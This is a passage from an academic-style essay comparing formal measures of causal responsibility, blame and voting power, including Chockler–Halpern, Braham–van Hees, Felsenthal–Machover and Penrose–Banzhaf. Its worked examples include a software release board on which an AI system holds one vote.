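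The same calculation works for the release board. Suppose that the AI system votes yes, and that Ana and Ben each vote yes half the time, independently. With probability 1/4 they both vote yes, and the system's vote has degree of responsibility 1/2. With probability 1/2 exactly one of them votes yes, and the system's vote has degree 1. Otherwise there is no release. The system's degree of blame is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8. Dahl's subtraction gave 1/2 for the same voting pattern. The extra 1/8 comes from the unanimous meetings, where the system is partly responsible for the release even though it could not have stopped it by voting no. So even before the event, the degree of blame does not simply measure how much difference an agent can expect to make.

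The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, who dies of a side effect. If the doctor had no idea that the drug could kill, the degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. A lawyer will argue that the doctor should have read the medical literature, which documents the danger, and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor would then have believed, the degree of blame is high. The formula works with either set of probabilities, and the choice between them is a legal or moral one.

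A third way to assess blame is to use beliefs held after the event. Joe sprays insecticide on his corn, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone falls ill, there is a 10% chance that the spray will make the difference for Glenn, so the expected damage is $30. Once Glenn has a cold, we know that he is one of the 30 in 100 people who would get one after spraying, and for 10 of those 30 the spray was the cause. Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3, which corresponds to $100. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have differed on whether the relevant beliefs are those the agent held, those it should have held, or those it came to hold afterwards.

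This choice is harder to avoid when the agent is an AI system. Suppose the board releases software with a security hole after the AI system voted yes. To use the system's actual beliefs, an investigator needs the probability it assigned to a hole before voting. The investigator can ask the system, but its answer may not match whatever produced the vote. Unlike a human member, the system can also vote again on the same code, or on copies in which the hole is easier to see. That would show how its vote depends on the evidence, but votes alone wouldn't show whether it voted yes because it thought the risk was low or because it gave the risk little weight. Human agents pose a version of this problem too. Halpern mentions corporations that delete emails to hide what they knew.

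What the system should have believed is easier to work out, because it depends on the information the system had and what a competent reviewer would have concluded. This looks like the more practical standard for AI systems, but someone has to decide what counts as competent and which facts the system could have found out. The doctor could have measured the patient's blood pressure, whereas the system may have had no access to the file with the fault. In that case the sum gives the system little blame, and an inquiry would look at the people who gave it a vote without giving it the file.

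### Intention and the cost of alternatives

High responsibility and even high blame do not imply that anyone did wrong. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot and killed a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. Each of the three wounds would have been fatal alone, so no shot was a but-for cause of the death. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each shot a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because the other two must be removed before it becomes critical. An inquest found that the marksmen had fired lawfully. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out the agent's intentions and alternatives. They write that judging whether Truman acted wrongly in dropping the atom bombs also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

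Halpern returned to the omitted parts with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action a that the agent took with each alternative a′. Let δ be the probability that a leads to the outcome minus the probability that a′ does, or 0 if that is negative. This is Dahl's subtraction with a floor at zero. If c(a) is the expected cost to the agent of doing a, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

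δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The blameworthiness of a is the highest value that any alternative gives.

The second factor reduces an agent's blameworthiness when the only better option had a very high cost. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but he did nothing, and Tom died. Here δ is 1. If doing nothing has a cost of 0, giving up his life has a cost of 90, and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is 0.1. If N is 1,000, it is 0.91. So whoever picks N, not the formula, decides how much sacrifice we may demand of people.

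δ concerns one outcome at a time, so an agent can be blameworthy for one part of a disaster and not another. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2 without helping the other five. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who does nothing has blameworthiness 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

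Blameworthiness differs from the degree of responsibility when there is a backup. Suppose Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, Jones's vote changes nothing and his blameworthiness for Smith's taking office is 0, even if he wanted it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, but point out that in practice we could never be certain about the army. A group can also be highly blameworthy when its members are not. If each fisherman in a fleet justifiably believes that the others will overfish, he expects his own restraint to save nothing, and everyone's blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock can be close to 0. The fleet taken as a single agent could have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the older notions of responsibility and blame might help to divide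 the group's blameworthiness among its members, but they leave open how.

The definition of intention starts from a simple test of whether the agent would still have acted if the act had no effect on the outcome in question. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because he will inherit if Rufus dies. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If nothing could change Sibella's fate, he would still plant it, so he does not intend her death, though he can still be highly blameworthy for it. The simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead, because even if one death were certain, he would plant the bomb to cause the other. Under the full definition, the agent therefore intends to affect a smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were sure to turn out as they do under the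 act, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent. When Louis wants both dead, this set contains both deaths.

The modeler also chooses which alternatives to compare. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the equally well-paid job that everyone expected him to take. The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a driverless trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends the man's death if one variable covers both the collision and the death, but intends the collision and not the death if the model has a separate variable for each. The definition also assumes that the agent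 maximizes expected utility, so applying it to an AI system requires knowing the system's preferences as well as its beliefs.

### What people do when they assign responsibility

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) tested whether people assign responsibility according to the formula 1/(k+1). In the experiment, 69 participants each played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In every round, the players had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participant then saw everyone's error and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Participants were split into three groups with different rules for winning. In the first group, a team won if its errors added up to 6 or less. In the second, it won if no player was off by more than 2, and in the third, if at least one player had the exact answer.

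Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. The first based responsibility on the size of a player's error, the second used the but-for test, and the third used Chockler and Halpern's formula. Suppose the errors are 4, 1, 2 and 3 under the worst-player rule. The error of 4 and the error of 3 were each enough to lose the round, so neither player is a but-for cause and the but-for test gives everyone 0. The formula gives those two players 5 points each on the ten-point scale and the others 0. Across participants, the median correlation with the ratings was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the error-size model. The formula fit best for 52 participants and the error-size model for the other 17.

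This is good evidence that people don't judge responsibility by the but-for test, but weaker evidence that they follow the formula. The ratings rose gradually with the size of a player's error, whereas under the formula, responsibility jumps when the error becomes large enough to lose the round. All the players also had the same role, so people may instead have simply divided blame among everyone who failed, or gone easier on a player when others failed at the same task.

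*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used teams with unequal roles to exclude these explanations. Each team had four members, A, B, C and D, and won only if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. In the first experiment, 83 education students in Jerusalem read about chefs on a cooking show and rated their blame on a seven-point scale. In the second, 61 psychology students in London rated the blame of players in a computer game from 0 to 10. The table gives the mean blame that participants assigned to A, who failed in every case.

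| Who succeeded | A's degree by the formula | Experiment 1 (7-point scale) | Experiment 2 (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B only | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C only | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

A's blame depended on whether B or C succeeded, so people were not merely dividing blame among those who failed. A's blame fell when B succeeded, since B's success made A's unnecessary, and it was highest when C and D had both succeeded, so that a success by A would have been enough to win. C's success should also have raised A's blame above its level when everyone failed, but neither experiment found a statistically significant increase. When all four failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although each of the four has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

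Zultan and colleagues traced this second failure to the formula's use of only the shortest route to a contingency in which the player is critical. A has one such route, in which C and D succeed. D has two, because C must succeed along with either A or B. Their revised formula replaces k with 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + ...), where n₁, n₂, ... are the numbers of changes along the separate routes. D's two routes have two changes each, which gives k = 1 and a degree of 1/2, while A stays at 1/3. A third experiment, with 40 participants in the United States, used a team that won if D succeeded together with either C or both A and B. When everyone fails, the original formula gives C and D 1/2 each, and the revised one raises D to 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 20, participants gave D 19.25, C 15.35, B 13.35 and A 13.00, which matches the order given by the revised formula. However, C received less blame when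 B succeeded than when everyone failed, and neither version of the formula allows for that.

People also seem to care about how important a member looked before anyone acted. Lagnado and colleagues built a model that combines this importance with how close the member came to making a difference. The model accounted for the earlier results, and a new experiment that varied both factors supported it. Intentions also matter. In *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), participants judged teams whose members each chose one of three dice with different prices and odds, and then rolled it. Both the choice and the roll affected the ratings, but more participants relied on the choice than on the roll.

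A measure of responsibility can be useful, to an engineer for example, without matching people's judgments in these experiments. But if it is to replace the ordinary vocabulary of power and responsibility, its users will expect it to rank the members of a committee roughly as they would. The 2004 formula (the one with the shortest route) is good at separating members who could have made a difference from those who could not, but worse at ranking members whose roles differ.

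### Fault tolerance and the cost of computing

Engineers can use the degree of responsibility without assigning blame. If a component has degree 1 for a system working correctly, its failure alone would bring the system down. Chockler and Halpern consider a program that must at some point reach a state where a condition p holds. If p holds in only one state, that state has degree 1. If p holds in three, each has degree 1/3, and the program still meets its requirement if p fails to hold in any two of them. Many low degrees can also indicate that the program contains redundant states or that the written requirement is incomplete, perhaps because p had to happen three times.

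A designer who wants a robust system therefore wants agents to have low degrees of responsibility, whereas an investigator looking for someone to answer for a failure would prefer to find a high degree. If the release board grew from three members to eleven, a unanimous decision would stand even if five members changed their votes, and no member would have a degree of responsibility above 1/6 for a unanimous mistake.

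Finding causes and degrees of responsibility can take a lot of computation. Under the 2015 version, every variable outside the suspected cause is either frozen or left free, so 30 such variables allow about a billion combinations. For the 2001 version, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when all variables have two values, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and no one knows a method that is fast in every case. With more than two values, the problem moves up a level in difficulty, because we have to find one contingency that works for every way of resetting the variables in the causal process. Chockler and Halpern proved that computing the degree of responsibility is only a little harder than deciding whether something is a cause. A program can test whether the degree is at least some value and halve the range each time, which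 takes about ten tests for a model with 1,000 variables, although each test is itself hard. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness needs no search through contingencies, and the time to compute it grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents approximate methods for finding all the causes of an event under the 2015 version. The basic method changes or freezes one variable at a time, keeps a fixed number of the most promising combinations and extends those. It discards any combination that only adds to a cause already found. Someone has to write a rule of thumb for each kind of problem to judge which combinations are promising. A second method works backwards from the outcome, searching the variables that affect it directly, then the variables that affect those, and so on. Reyd and colleagues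 proved that the exact form of this method finds every cause. A third method is for systems with random behavior, and uses most of its trials on the combinations whose effect is still uncertain.

The methods were tested on a model in which several attackers try to steal a master key. With ten attackers and more than 100 variables, the backward search found the complete set of causes in a little over a second on average. The sampling method cut the number of trials by up to 37% with little loss of accuracy. Both methods find causes rather than degrees of responsibility, but in a simple case the degree can be worked out from the size of the smallest cause. In the 11–0 election, the smallest cause that includes a given vote has six members, so that vote's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

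The backward search also needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which. When Reyd and colleagues added false connections to the diagrams of 300 small random models, the search still found every cause but took longer. When they removed up to one true connection per variable, the share of models it solved completely fell from 100% to 40%, and with up to two removed, to 14%. An investigator who did not know that a supplier's update had changed how the AI system votes would trace the faulty release only as far back as the vote.

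## Why do different measures give the same agent different shares?

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends on how far the actual situation is from one in which an agent's action would decide the outcome. Braham and van Hees instead count the sufficient sets to which each agent's action was necessary, and give each agent a share of the total. The two methods can rank the same agents differently, and so can two versions of the counting method.

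### Five voters and one proposal

Braham and van Hees compare measures using a committee of five. A proposal passes if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four voters do, and all five vote yes. Voter 1's vote is enough by itself, and so are any three votes from the other four. Every vote therefore meets the NESS test, although none is a but-for cause.

They count sets because they think causation does not come in degrees within a single set. Suppose that five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, that a proposal needs 51 votes to pass, and that only the first two members vote yes. The first member has more votes than the second, but the proposal needed both of them to pass, so they are equally causes. An agent contributes more only by being necessary to more sets.

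The result depends on which sets we count. The strong form of the NESS test allows only minimal sets, in which every vote is necessary. There are five of these: voter 1 alone, and the four groups of three among the other four voters. Voter 1 belongs to one set and each of the others belongs to three, which makes 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 memberships. Voter 1 therefore has a share of 1/13, and each of the others has 3/13.

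Braham and van Hees find this result questionable, because voter 1 can do alone what the others can only do together. They prefer the weak form, which counts every sufficient set in which the voter is critical. Voter 1 is critical in the 11 sets that contain voter 1 and at most two others: one with no others, four with one other and six with two. Each other voter is critical only in sets of exactly three voters that exclude voter 1, and belongs to three such sets. The total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so voter 1's share rises to 11/23 and each other voter's share falls to 3/23.

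Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a third answer:

- Voter 1's vote decides the result only if at most two of the other four vote yes. All four did, so two of them must switch. That gives k = 2 and a degree of 1/3.
- Voter 2's vote decides the result only if voter 1 votes no and exactly two of voters 3, 4 and 5 vote yes. Voter 1 must switch, and so must one of the other three. Again k = 2 and the degree is 1/3.
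- The same reasoning gives voters 3, 4 and 5 a degree of 1/3 each.

The formula gives all five voters the same degree because it uses only the distance to the nearest situation in which a vote is critical. Voter 1 is critical in 11 combinations of the other votes and voter 2 in three, the same numbers that Braham and van Hees count. In one of voter 1's 11, everyone else votes no and the proposal still passes, but that situation is four changes away and the nearest is only two. The revised formula that Zultan and colleagues proposed includes every separate shortest route. Voter 1 has six routes of two changes and each of the others has three, so voter 1's degree becomes 3/4 and each of the others' becomes 3/5.

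Chockler and Halpern also mention the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds to the group over all the orders in which the agents could join. Voter 1 completes a winning group when joining first, second or third, so the value is 3/5 for voter 1 and 1/10 for each of the others. Braham and van Hees reject the Shapley value because it assumes that an agent's values in two games add up when the games are combined. Combining two situations can create a new causal structure, and they see no reason why the old values should determine the new ones.

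### Shares and absolute amounts

Braham and van Hees wanted shares that add up to 1 so that they could compare agents and eventually help distribute punishments and rewards. Felsenthal and Machover object that a share leaves out how much responsibility there is to divide. If three voters all say yes, each has a share of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity, so the shares don't show the extra responsibility each has under unanimity.

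They also argue that the counts overlap, so they cannot be treated as shares of a fixed total. When two voters form a bare majority, both are critical in the same winning coalition (a group whose yes votes are enough to pass the proposal), and both voters' counts include that coalition.

Felsenthal and Machover propose an absolute measure instead, which they take from James Coleman's "power to prevent action". It divides the number of winning coalitions in which a voter is critical by the total number of winning coalitions. This is the probability that the voter could have stopped the proposal, given that it passed and that all combinations of votes were equally likely beforehand. With three voters and majority rule, there are four winning coalitions (three pairs and the full committee), and each voter is critical in two of them, so each gets 1/2. Under unanimity, the full committee is the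 only winning coalition and every voter is critical in it, so each gets 1.

The committee of five has 21 winning coalitions, 16 with voter 1 and 5 without. The absolute measure is therefore 11/21 for voter 1 and 3/21, or 1/7, for each of the others. The table compares the measures when everyone votes yes.

| Measure | Committee of five: voter 1 | Committee of five: each other voter | Three voters, majority | Three voters, unanimity |
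|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of minimal sufficient sets | 1/13 | 3/13 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of sets in which the voter is critical | 11/23 | 3/23 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Felsenthal and Machover's measure | 11/21 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows agree for committees of three, but not for larger ones. In an 11–0 vote under majority rule, Felsenthal and Machover's measure gives each voter about 0.25, while Chockler and Halpern's gives 1/6. At 1001–0, the figures are about 0.025 and 0.002. Both measures assign each voter less responsibility as the majority grows, but Chockler and Halpern's falls much faster.

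Felsenthal and Machover's measure is also one-sided. Voter 1 could pass the proposal alone and gets 11/21, while a member of the unanimous committee could pass nothing alone and gets 1. These values make sense for the ability to prevent an outcome, but finding out who could have brought it about requires a different measure.

When the vote is not unanimous, we also have to decide which coalitions to count. Suppose that a proposal passes with the votes of a, b and c, of a, b and d, or of a, e and f. Everyone except f votes yes. The vote of e could have mattered only if f had voted yes too. If we count coalitions that include f, e's responsibility is 5/17, and if we don't, it is 0. Felsenthal and Machover first suggest that the answer depends on whether a no vote is an act like any other or merely the default. They then give a stronger reason for leaving out those who voted no. Suppose that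 only a, b, e and f vote yes. Either e or f could have stopped the proposal by voting no, but b could not. Yet if we count every possible coalition, b gets 9/17 and e and f get only 5/17 each. Counting only coalitions of actual yes voters gives b 0 and the other three 1. The 2005 revision of the Halpern–Pearl definition also does not count e's vote as a cause in the first case, just as it did not count loading the gun that nobody fired.

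### Buying a vote and taking over a polluter

Shares can also fall when an agent does more. Felsenthal and Machover describe seven voters with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, who need 11 votes to pass a bill and all support it. The largest voter is critical in all 33 winning coalitions, the second in 31, and each small voter in one, for a total of 69. The largest voter's share is therefore 33/69, or 47.8%, which happens to be 11/23 again. The largest voter then buys one of the single votes, and everyone who still has a vote supports the bill as before. If we leave out the voter who sold, there are 17 winning coalitions. The largest voter is critical in all of them, the second in 15, and each of the four remaining small voters in one, for a total of 36. The largest voter's share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%, although this voter now casts seven votes for the bill instead of six.

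The largest voter's share falls because the purchase made the remaining small voters more important. Before it, a bill that the second-largest voter opposed needed the votes of all five small voters, and now it needs only the remaining four. Felsenthal and Machover's absolute measure gives the largest voter 1 before and after the purchase, because no bill can pass without that voter. Each remaining small voter rises from 1/33 to 1/17. They accept that an authority may need shares to divide a fixed fine or reward. But if the voters were firms dumping a toxin into a river and these shares divided the fine, the worst polluter could take over a smaller one, dump the toxin of both, and pay less.

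Braham and van Hees deal with takeovers by counting actions instead of agents. In their example, three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin is enough to kill all the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. Firm 1 then takes over Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins. If we count firms, Firm 1 and Firm 2 now have 1/2 each. Braham and van Hees think this is wrong, because the same toxins are in the river and only the owner of one has changed. They therefore treat each act of dumping as if a separate firm had done it, calculate the shares, and add up the shares for each actual firm. Firm 1 gets 2/3 and Firm 2 gets 1/3.

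One way to assign shares for different amounts of the same toxin is to divide the amounts into equal units. Suppose one firm dumps 2 liters, another dumps half a liter, and 1 liter is enough to kill the fish. There are five half-liter units, and any two are enough, so each unit has a share of 1/5. The first firm gets 4/5 and the second gets 1/5.

This method also removes the paradox of the bought vote, at least for polluters. The seven firms dump 16 units between them, any 11 of which are enough to kill the fish, and by symmetry each unit has a share of 1/16. When the largest firm takes over a small one, its share rises from 6/16 to 7/16. But when all the units are alike, the shares are always proportional to the amounts dumped, whatever the threshold. Measuring those amounts would give the same answer, and the shares no longer reflect that only the largest firm could have saved the fish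 by holding back.

The method also gives a share to agents who could not have changed the outcome. Suppose that Firm 1 dumps toxins T1 and T3, Firm 2 dumps T2, and either T1 alone or T2 and T3 together are enough to kill the fish. Firm 2 could neither kill the fish by itself nor save them, but its share is 1/5. Braham and van Hees defend this by pointing to a similar situation where Firm 1 dumps only T3, so whether the fish die depends on Firm 2. That seems a reasonable basis for fining Firm 2, which did help to poison the river, but it would be a strange basis for saying that Firm 2 controlled whether the fish died.

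It is less clear that counting actions works for votes. In answer to a related objection from the theory of voting power, Braham and van Hees argue that moving votes from one member to another changes what each action does and so changes the causal relations. That is true if the buyer has to cast all seven votes together, because the bought vote can no longer go against the other six. But if the buyer could split them, the purchase would change only who casts the bought vote, as with the toxins.

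Chockler and Halpern's formula has the same difficulty. In the example where any one of three toxins is enough, each firm has a degree of 1/3. After the takeover, Firm 2's degree is 1/2 in a model with one variable per firm, but still 1/3 in a model with one variable per toxin. Somebody has to decide what counts as one agent and one action before calculating anything, and this is harder when there are copies of an AI model.

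### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers conclude from such disagreements that the measures have nothing to measure. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, asks whether a cause contributes more by being closer to sufficient for its effect or closer to necessary. Her example is a bean dish. The black beans make up much of it, but another kind of bean would do. The cilantro is a small ingredient, but no other herb can replace it. The beans contribute more if we go by sufficiency, and the cilantro if we go by necessity. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide between the two criteria, and concludes that causation only appears to come in degrees. The same difference separates voter 1, whose yes was sufficient but not necessary, from a member of the unanimous committee, whose yes was necessary but not sufficient.

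Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that we don't need degrees of causation and could not have them in the form their defenders want. Their argument is about causation between particular events, but they find it plausible that one general factor, such as smoking, can be a stronger cause of heart disease than another.

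Their first argument is that some other graded quantity can always explain why we hold one person more responsible than another. Suppose two people each release ten liters of toxic liquid near a lake, but nearly all of the second person's evaporates on the way. We can blame the first person more because he caused more pollution, without adding that he was more of a cause of it. A death has no larger and smaller parts to compare, but we can compare who planned more of the killing or hit the victim harder. Or suppose one company director loses a million dollars through mild carelessness, and a second loses a hundred thousand by taking out unauthorized loans. If the second seems more liable for the bankruptcy, it is because he was more negligent. Braham and van Hees themselves describe an officer who orders a prisoner's execution while a senior officer, who could have overruled him, says nothing.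 Their measure gives the two officers equal shares, but they hold the senior officer more responsible because of his authority.

Baron and colleagues call the general strategy "cutting out the middleman". Any theory of degrees of causation has to say what makes one thing more of a cause than another, such as being closer to necessary. We can use that feature to assign responsibility directly. They admit that one could try to eliminate causation itself in the same way, by talking only about what depends on what. So their first argument shows only that we can do without degrees of causation, and they need a second argument for giving them up.

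The second argument starts from their own paper. Suppose that one author had the idea without which it would not exist, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for something, such as how much gratitude the others owe or who should do the revisions. None of them deserves to be called the degree of causation. Combining them into an overall ranking doesn't help either, according to Baron and colleagues, because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining individual preferences. They apply four of Arrow's conditions to causes:

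- The method must work for any pattern of rankings.
- If one cause ranks above another in every respect, it must rank above it overall.
- The overall order of two causes must not depend on how they compare with a third.
- No single respect may always decide the result.

Arrow showed that no method of combining rankings into one complete ranking can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three things to rank.

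This argument is weaker for measures that produce numbers. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the causes in each respect. If we have scores on a common scale, a weighted average meets all four conditions. In the committee of five, the average of Chockler and Halpern's degree and Felsenthal and Machover's measure is 3/7 for voter 1 and 5/21 for each of the others. But we lack a reason to give the two measures equal weight. The facts of the vote do not determine how many steps closer to being critical are worth a given increase in the chance of being able to stop the proposal. So Baron and colleagues are right that the causal facts do not fix one overall ranking, though the theorem does not rule out choosing one.

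Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that causation can have degrees even if the criteria for measuring them conflict. Utilitarian and Kantian principles often conflict over which act is right, but hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Degrees are also compatible with the fact that something either is or is not a cause, since a belief either is or is not justified, yet one justified belief can be more justified than another. Demirtas adds that we would lose too much without degrees. People ask whether bad roads or bad driving did more to cause accidents, and they use the answer to decide how to spend money. Even if each such judgment had some other explanation, a single notion of degree would explain them all.

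This last point is the weakest, because the measures do not provide a single notion. In the committee of five, one measure gives voter 1 a much smaller share than the other voters, another gives voter 1 a much larger share, and a third gives all five equal shares. The comparison with morality is better, but it supports looking for the right measure more than using all of them.

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply to Baron and colleagues that degrees need not be unique to be useful. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give graded answers in experiments may be reporting how confident they are that something was a cause. Illari and colleagues cite a study in which some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. People's ratings also follow the structure of the task across different scales, which would be surprising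 if the scales had merely prompted graded answers.

They also argue that scientists usually have too many causes to choose from. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar dropped one morning may have exercised the day before, taken insulin and eaten breakfast. To prevent another drop, they need to know which of these mattered most. It is useful to learn that exercise made the drop more likely, and also earlier or more severe, even if nobody can combine these effects into one number.

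The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Baron and colleagues accept that the underlying quantities exist and matter. Illari and colleagues take no position on the metaphysics and agree that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call these quantities degrees of causation.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

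Someone who only wants a useful measure doesn't have to settle that dispute, but still has to choose a measure. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, base the choice on the measure's purpose, which for them is to track moral responsibility when everything else, such as what the agents knew, is equal. They set two conditions for such a measure.

On one view, two causes should not get the same score merely because both were necessary. If one company dumps nine units of a chemical, another dumps one, and it takes ten to wipe out a species of fish, this view holds the first company more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives both companies a degree of responsibility of 1. Braham and van Hees's method gives each company a share of 1/2 if we count companies, but gives the first 9/10 and the second 1/10 if we count units.

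The second condition is that adding independent causes should not reduce an agent's score. If two companies each dump enough to kill the fish, neither becomes less responsible because a third does the same. Otherwise, as the philosopher Michael Zimmerman remarked, a wrongdoer could escape responsibility by inviting more friends to take part. All the measures in the table fail this condition. When a third company is added, the score of each of the first two falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on Chockler and Halpern's formula and on both of Braham and van Hees's counts, and from 1/3 to 1/7 on Felsenthal and Machover's measure. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs conclude that a measure for moral purposes should reflect how close an agent's action comes to being sufficient for the outcome.

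That conclusion is persuasive for polluters and assassins, but it would be wrong for an engineer, who adds a backup component to lower the scores of the existing ones. It also doesn't suit a court dividing a fixed sum of money, because the shares must add up to 1, so somebody's share has to shrink when there is another polluter.

The measures are therefore still useful for narrower questions. Chockler and Halpern's degree shows how many other things would have had to change before an agent mattered, and Felsenthal and Machover's shows how often a voter could have blocked a result. Braham and van Hees's method can be used to divide a bill if everyone agrees on what counts as one action. A measure can still give a poor answer to its own question, such as a share of 1/13 for a voter who could have passed the proposal alone. But "more of a cause" is too vague to replace "more powerful" unless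 a measure is named. A committee member who hears that the AI system on the board was more of a cause of a release than she was would need to ask whether that means it could have approved the release without her or could have stopped it.

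## Is voting power already a measure of causation?

A voting rule determines which result each combination of votes produces, so scholars can calculate both power and causal responsibility from it and check whether the numbers agree.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose proposed the standard measure of voting power in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. To calculate it for one voter, we list every way the other members could vote and count the cases in which the voter is critical, meaning that a change in this one vote would change the result. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so

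Penrose–Banzhaf power = (number of cases in which the voter is critical) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

On the release board, Ana's and Ben's votes can combine in four ways, and the AI system is critical in the two where they disagree. Its power is therefore 1/2, and so is each engineer's. If a release required unanimity, a member would be critical only when the other two both voted yes, and each member's power would be 1/4.

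Power in this sense can differ greatly from vote share. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, by the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, describes a council in which three parties control 60%, 30% and 10% of the votes and a majority decides. The largest party has a power of 1 and the other two have 0, although one of them has three times as many votes as the other. If a proposal instead needs the largest party and at least one other, the powers are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

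If an extra yes vote can never defeat a proposal, a critical voter is always on the winning side, and their vote is a but-for cause of the result. A voter's Penrose–Banzhaf power is therefore the probability that their vote will be a but-for cause of the result, whether the proposal passes or fails, if all patterns of votes are equally likely. Voting theorists have been measuring a kind of causation since 1946, although they average it over all possible patterns of votes.

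The assumption of equal likelihood is meant to exclude everything except the voting rule, not to predict how people will vote. The index therefore measures the power that comes with a seat, whoever sits in it. Many writers also divide each voter's count by the total for all voters, so that the figures add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover regard the undivided figure as the proper measure of influence, for the same reason they prefer an absolute measure of responsibility.

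### A game made from the actual votes

Braham and van Hees proved a result that connects their measure of causal contribution to this index. Their preferred measure, in the form that counts actions instead of agents, equals a sum of Penrose–Banzhaf shares. But the shares belong to a new game, which we construct from what people actually did:

1. Treat every action that somebody performed as a separate player.
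2. Call a set of these players a winning coalition if those actions alone would have been enough for the outcome.
3. Calculate each player's Penrose–Banzhaf share in this game.

The proposition is then

causal contribution of agent i = the sum of the shares of all the actions that i performed.

The proof is short because both sides count the sets of actions that were enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without the action in question.

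Suppose Ana and the AI system vote yes, Ben votes no, and the company releases the software. In the new game, the two yes votes form a winning coalition with or without Ben's no. Both yes votes are critical in every winning coalition and Ben's vote never is, so Ana and the AI system each contribute 1/2 and Ben contributes 0. Under the board's own rule, however, each member has 1/3 of the voting power. For this board, the two games coincide only when the vote is unanimous, for or against, and each member then contributes 1/3.

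The proposition therefore equates an agent's contribution with the power of its actions in a game that nobody can define until everyone has voted. When the meeting began, Ben had as much power as the AI system. Braham and van Hees present the result with Hobbes's remark that power and cause are the same thing, but they end their paper by saying that we still lack a measure of what we can do, not just of what we have done.

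An example from Braham and van Hees shows how much voting power and causal contribution can differ. In the committee whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal, the first three members vote for a proposal that will foreseeably harm someone. The first two have enough votes to pass it, and the third member's vote is not a necessary part of any sufficient set, so its contribution is 0. If one of the other small members had also voted yes, the third member's vote would have been a cause, because 35 + 15 + 15 is enough. Braham and van Hees suggest that the third member may be blameworthy anyway, since only luck kept the vote from contributing. That member's Penrose–Banzhaf power is 3/16 in either case, because it does not depend on how the members actually vote.

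### Building power from responsibility

We can also try to derive power from responsibility. If power is what an agent can cause, a natural measure is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect before anyone votes. This is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which came to 5/8 for a yes vote by the AI system. The table also covers no votes and decisions to hold the software back. It groups the board's eight possible vote patterns by who agrees with whom.

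| Votes | Number of patterns | Is the AI system critical? | Its degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2 | No | 1/2 |
| The AI system and one engineer outvote the other | 4 | Yes | 1 |
| The two engineers outvote the AI system | 2 | No | 0 |

If all eight patterns are equally likely, the expected degree is again

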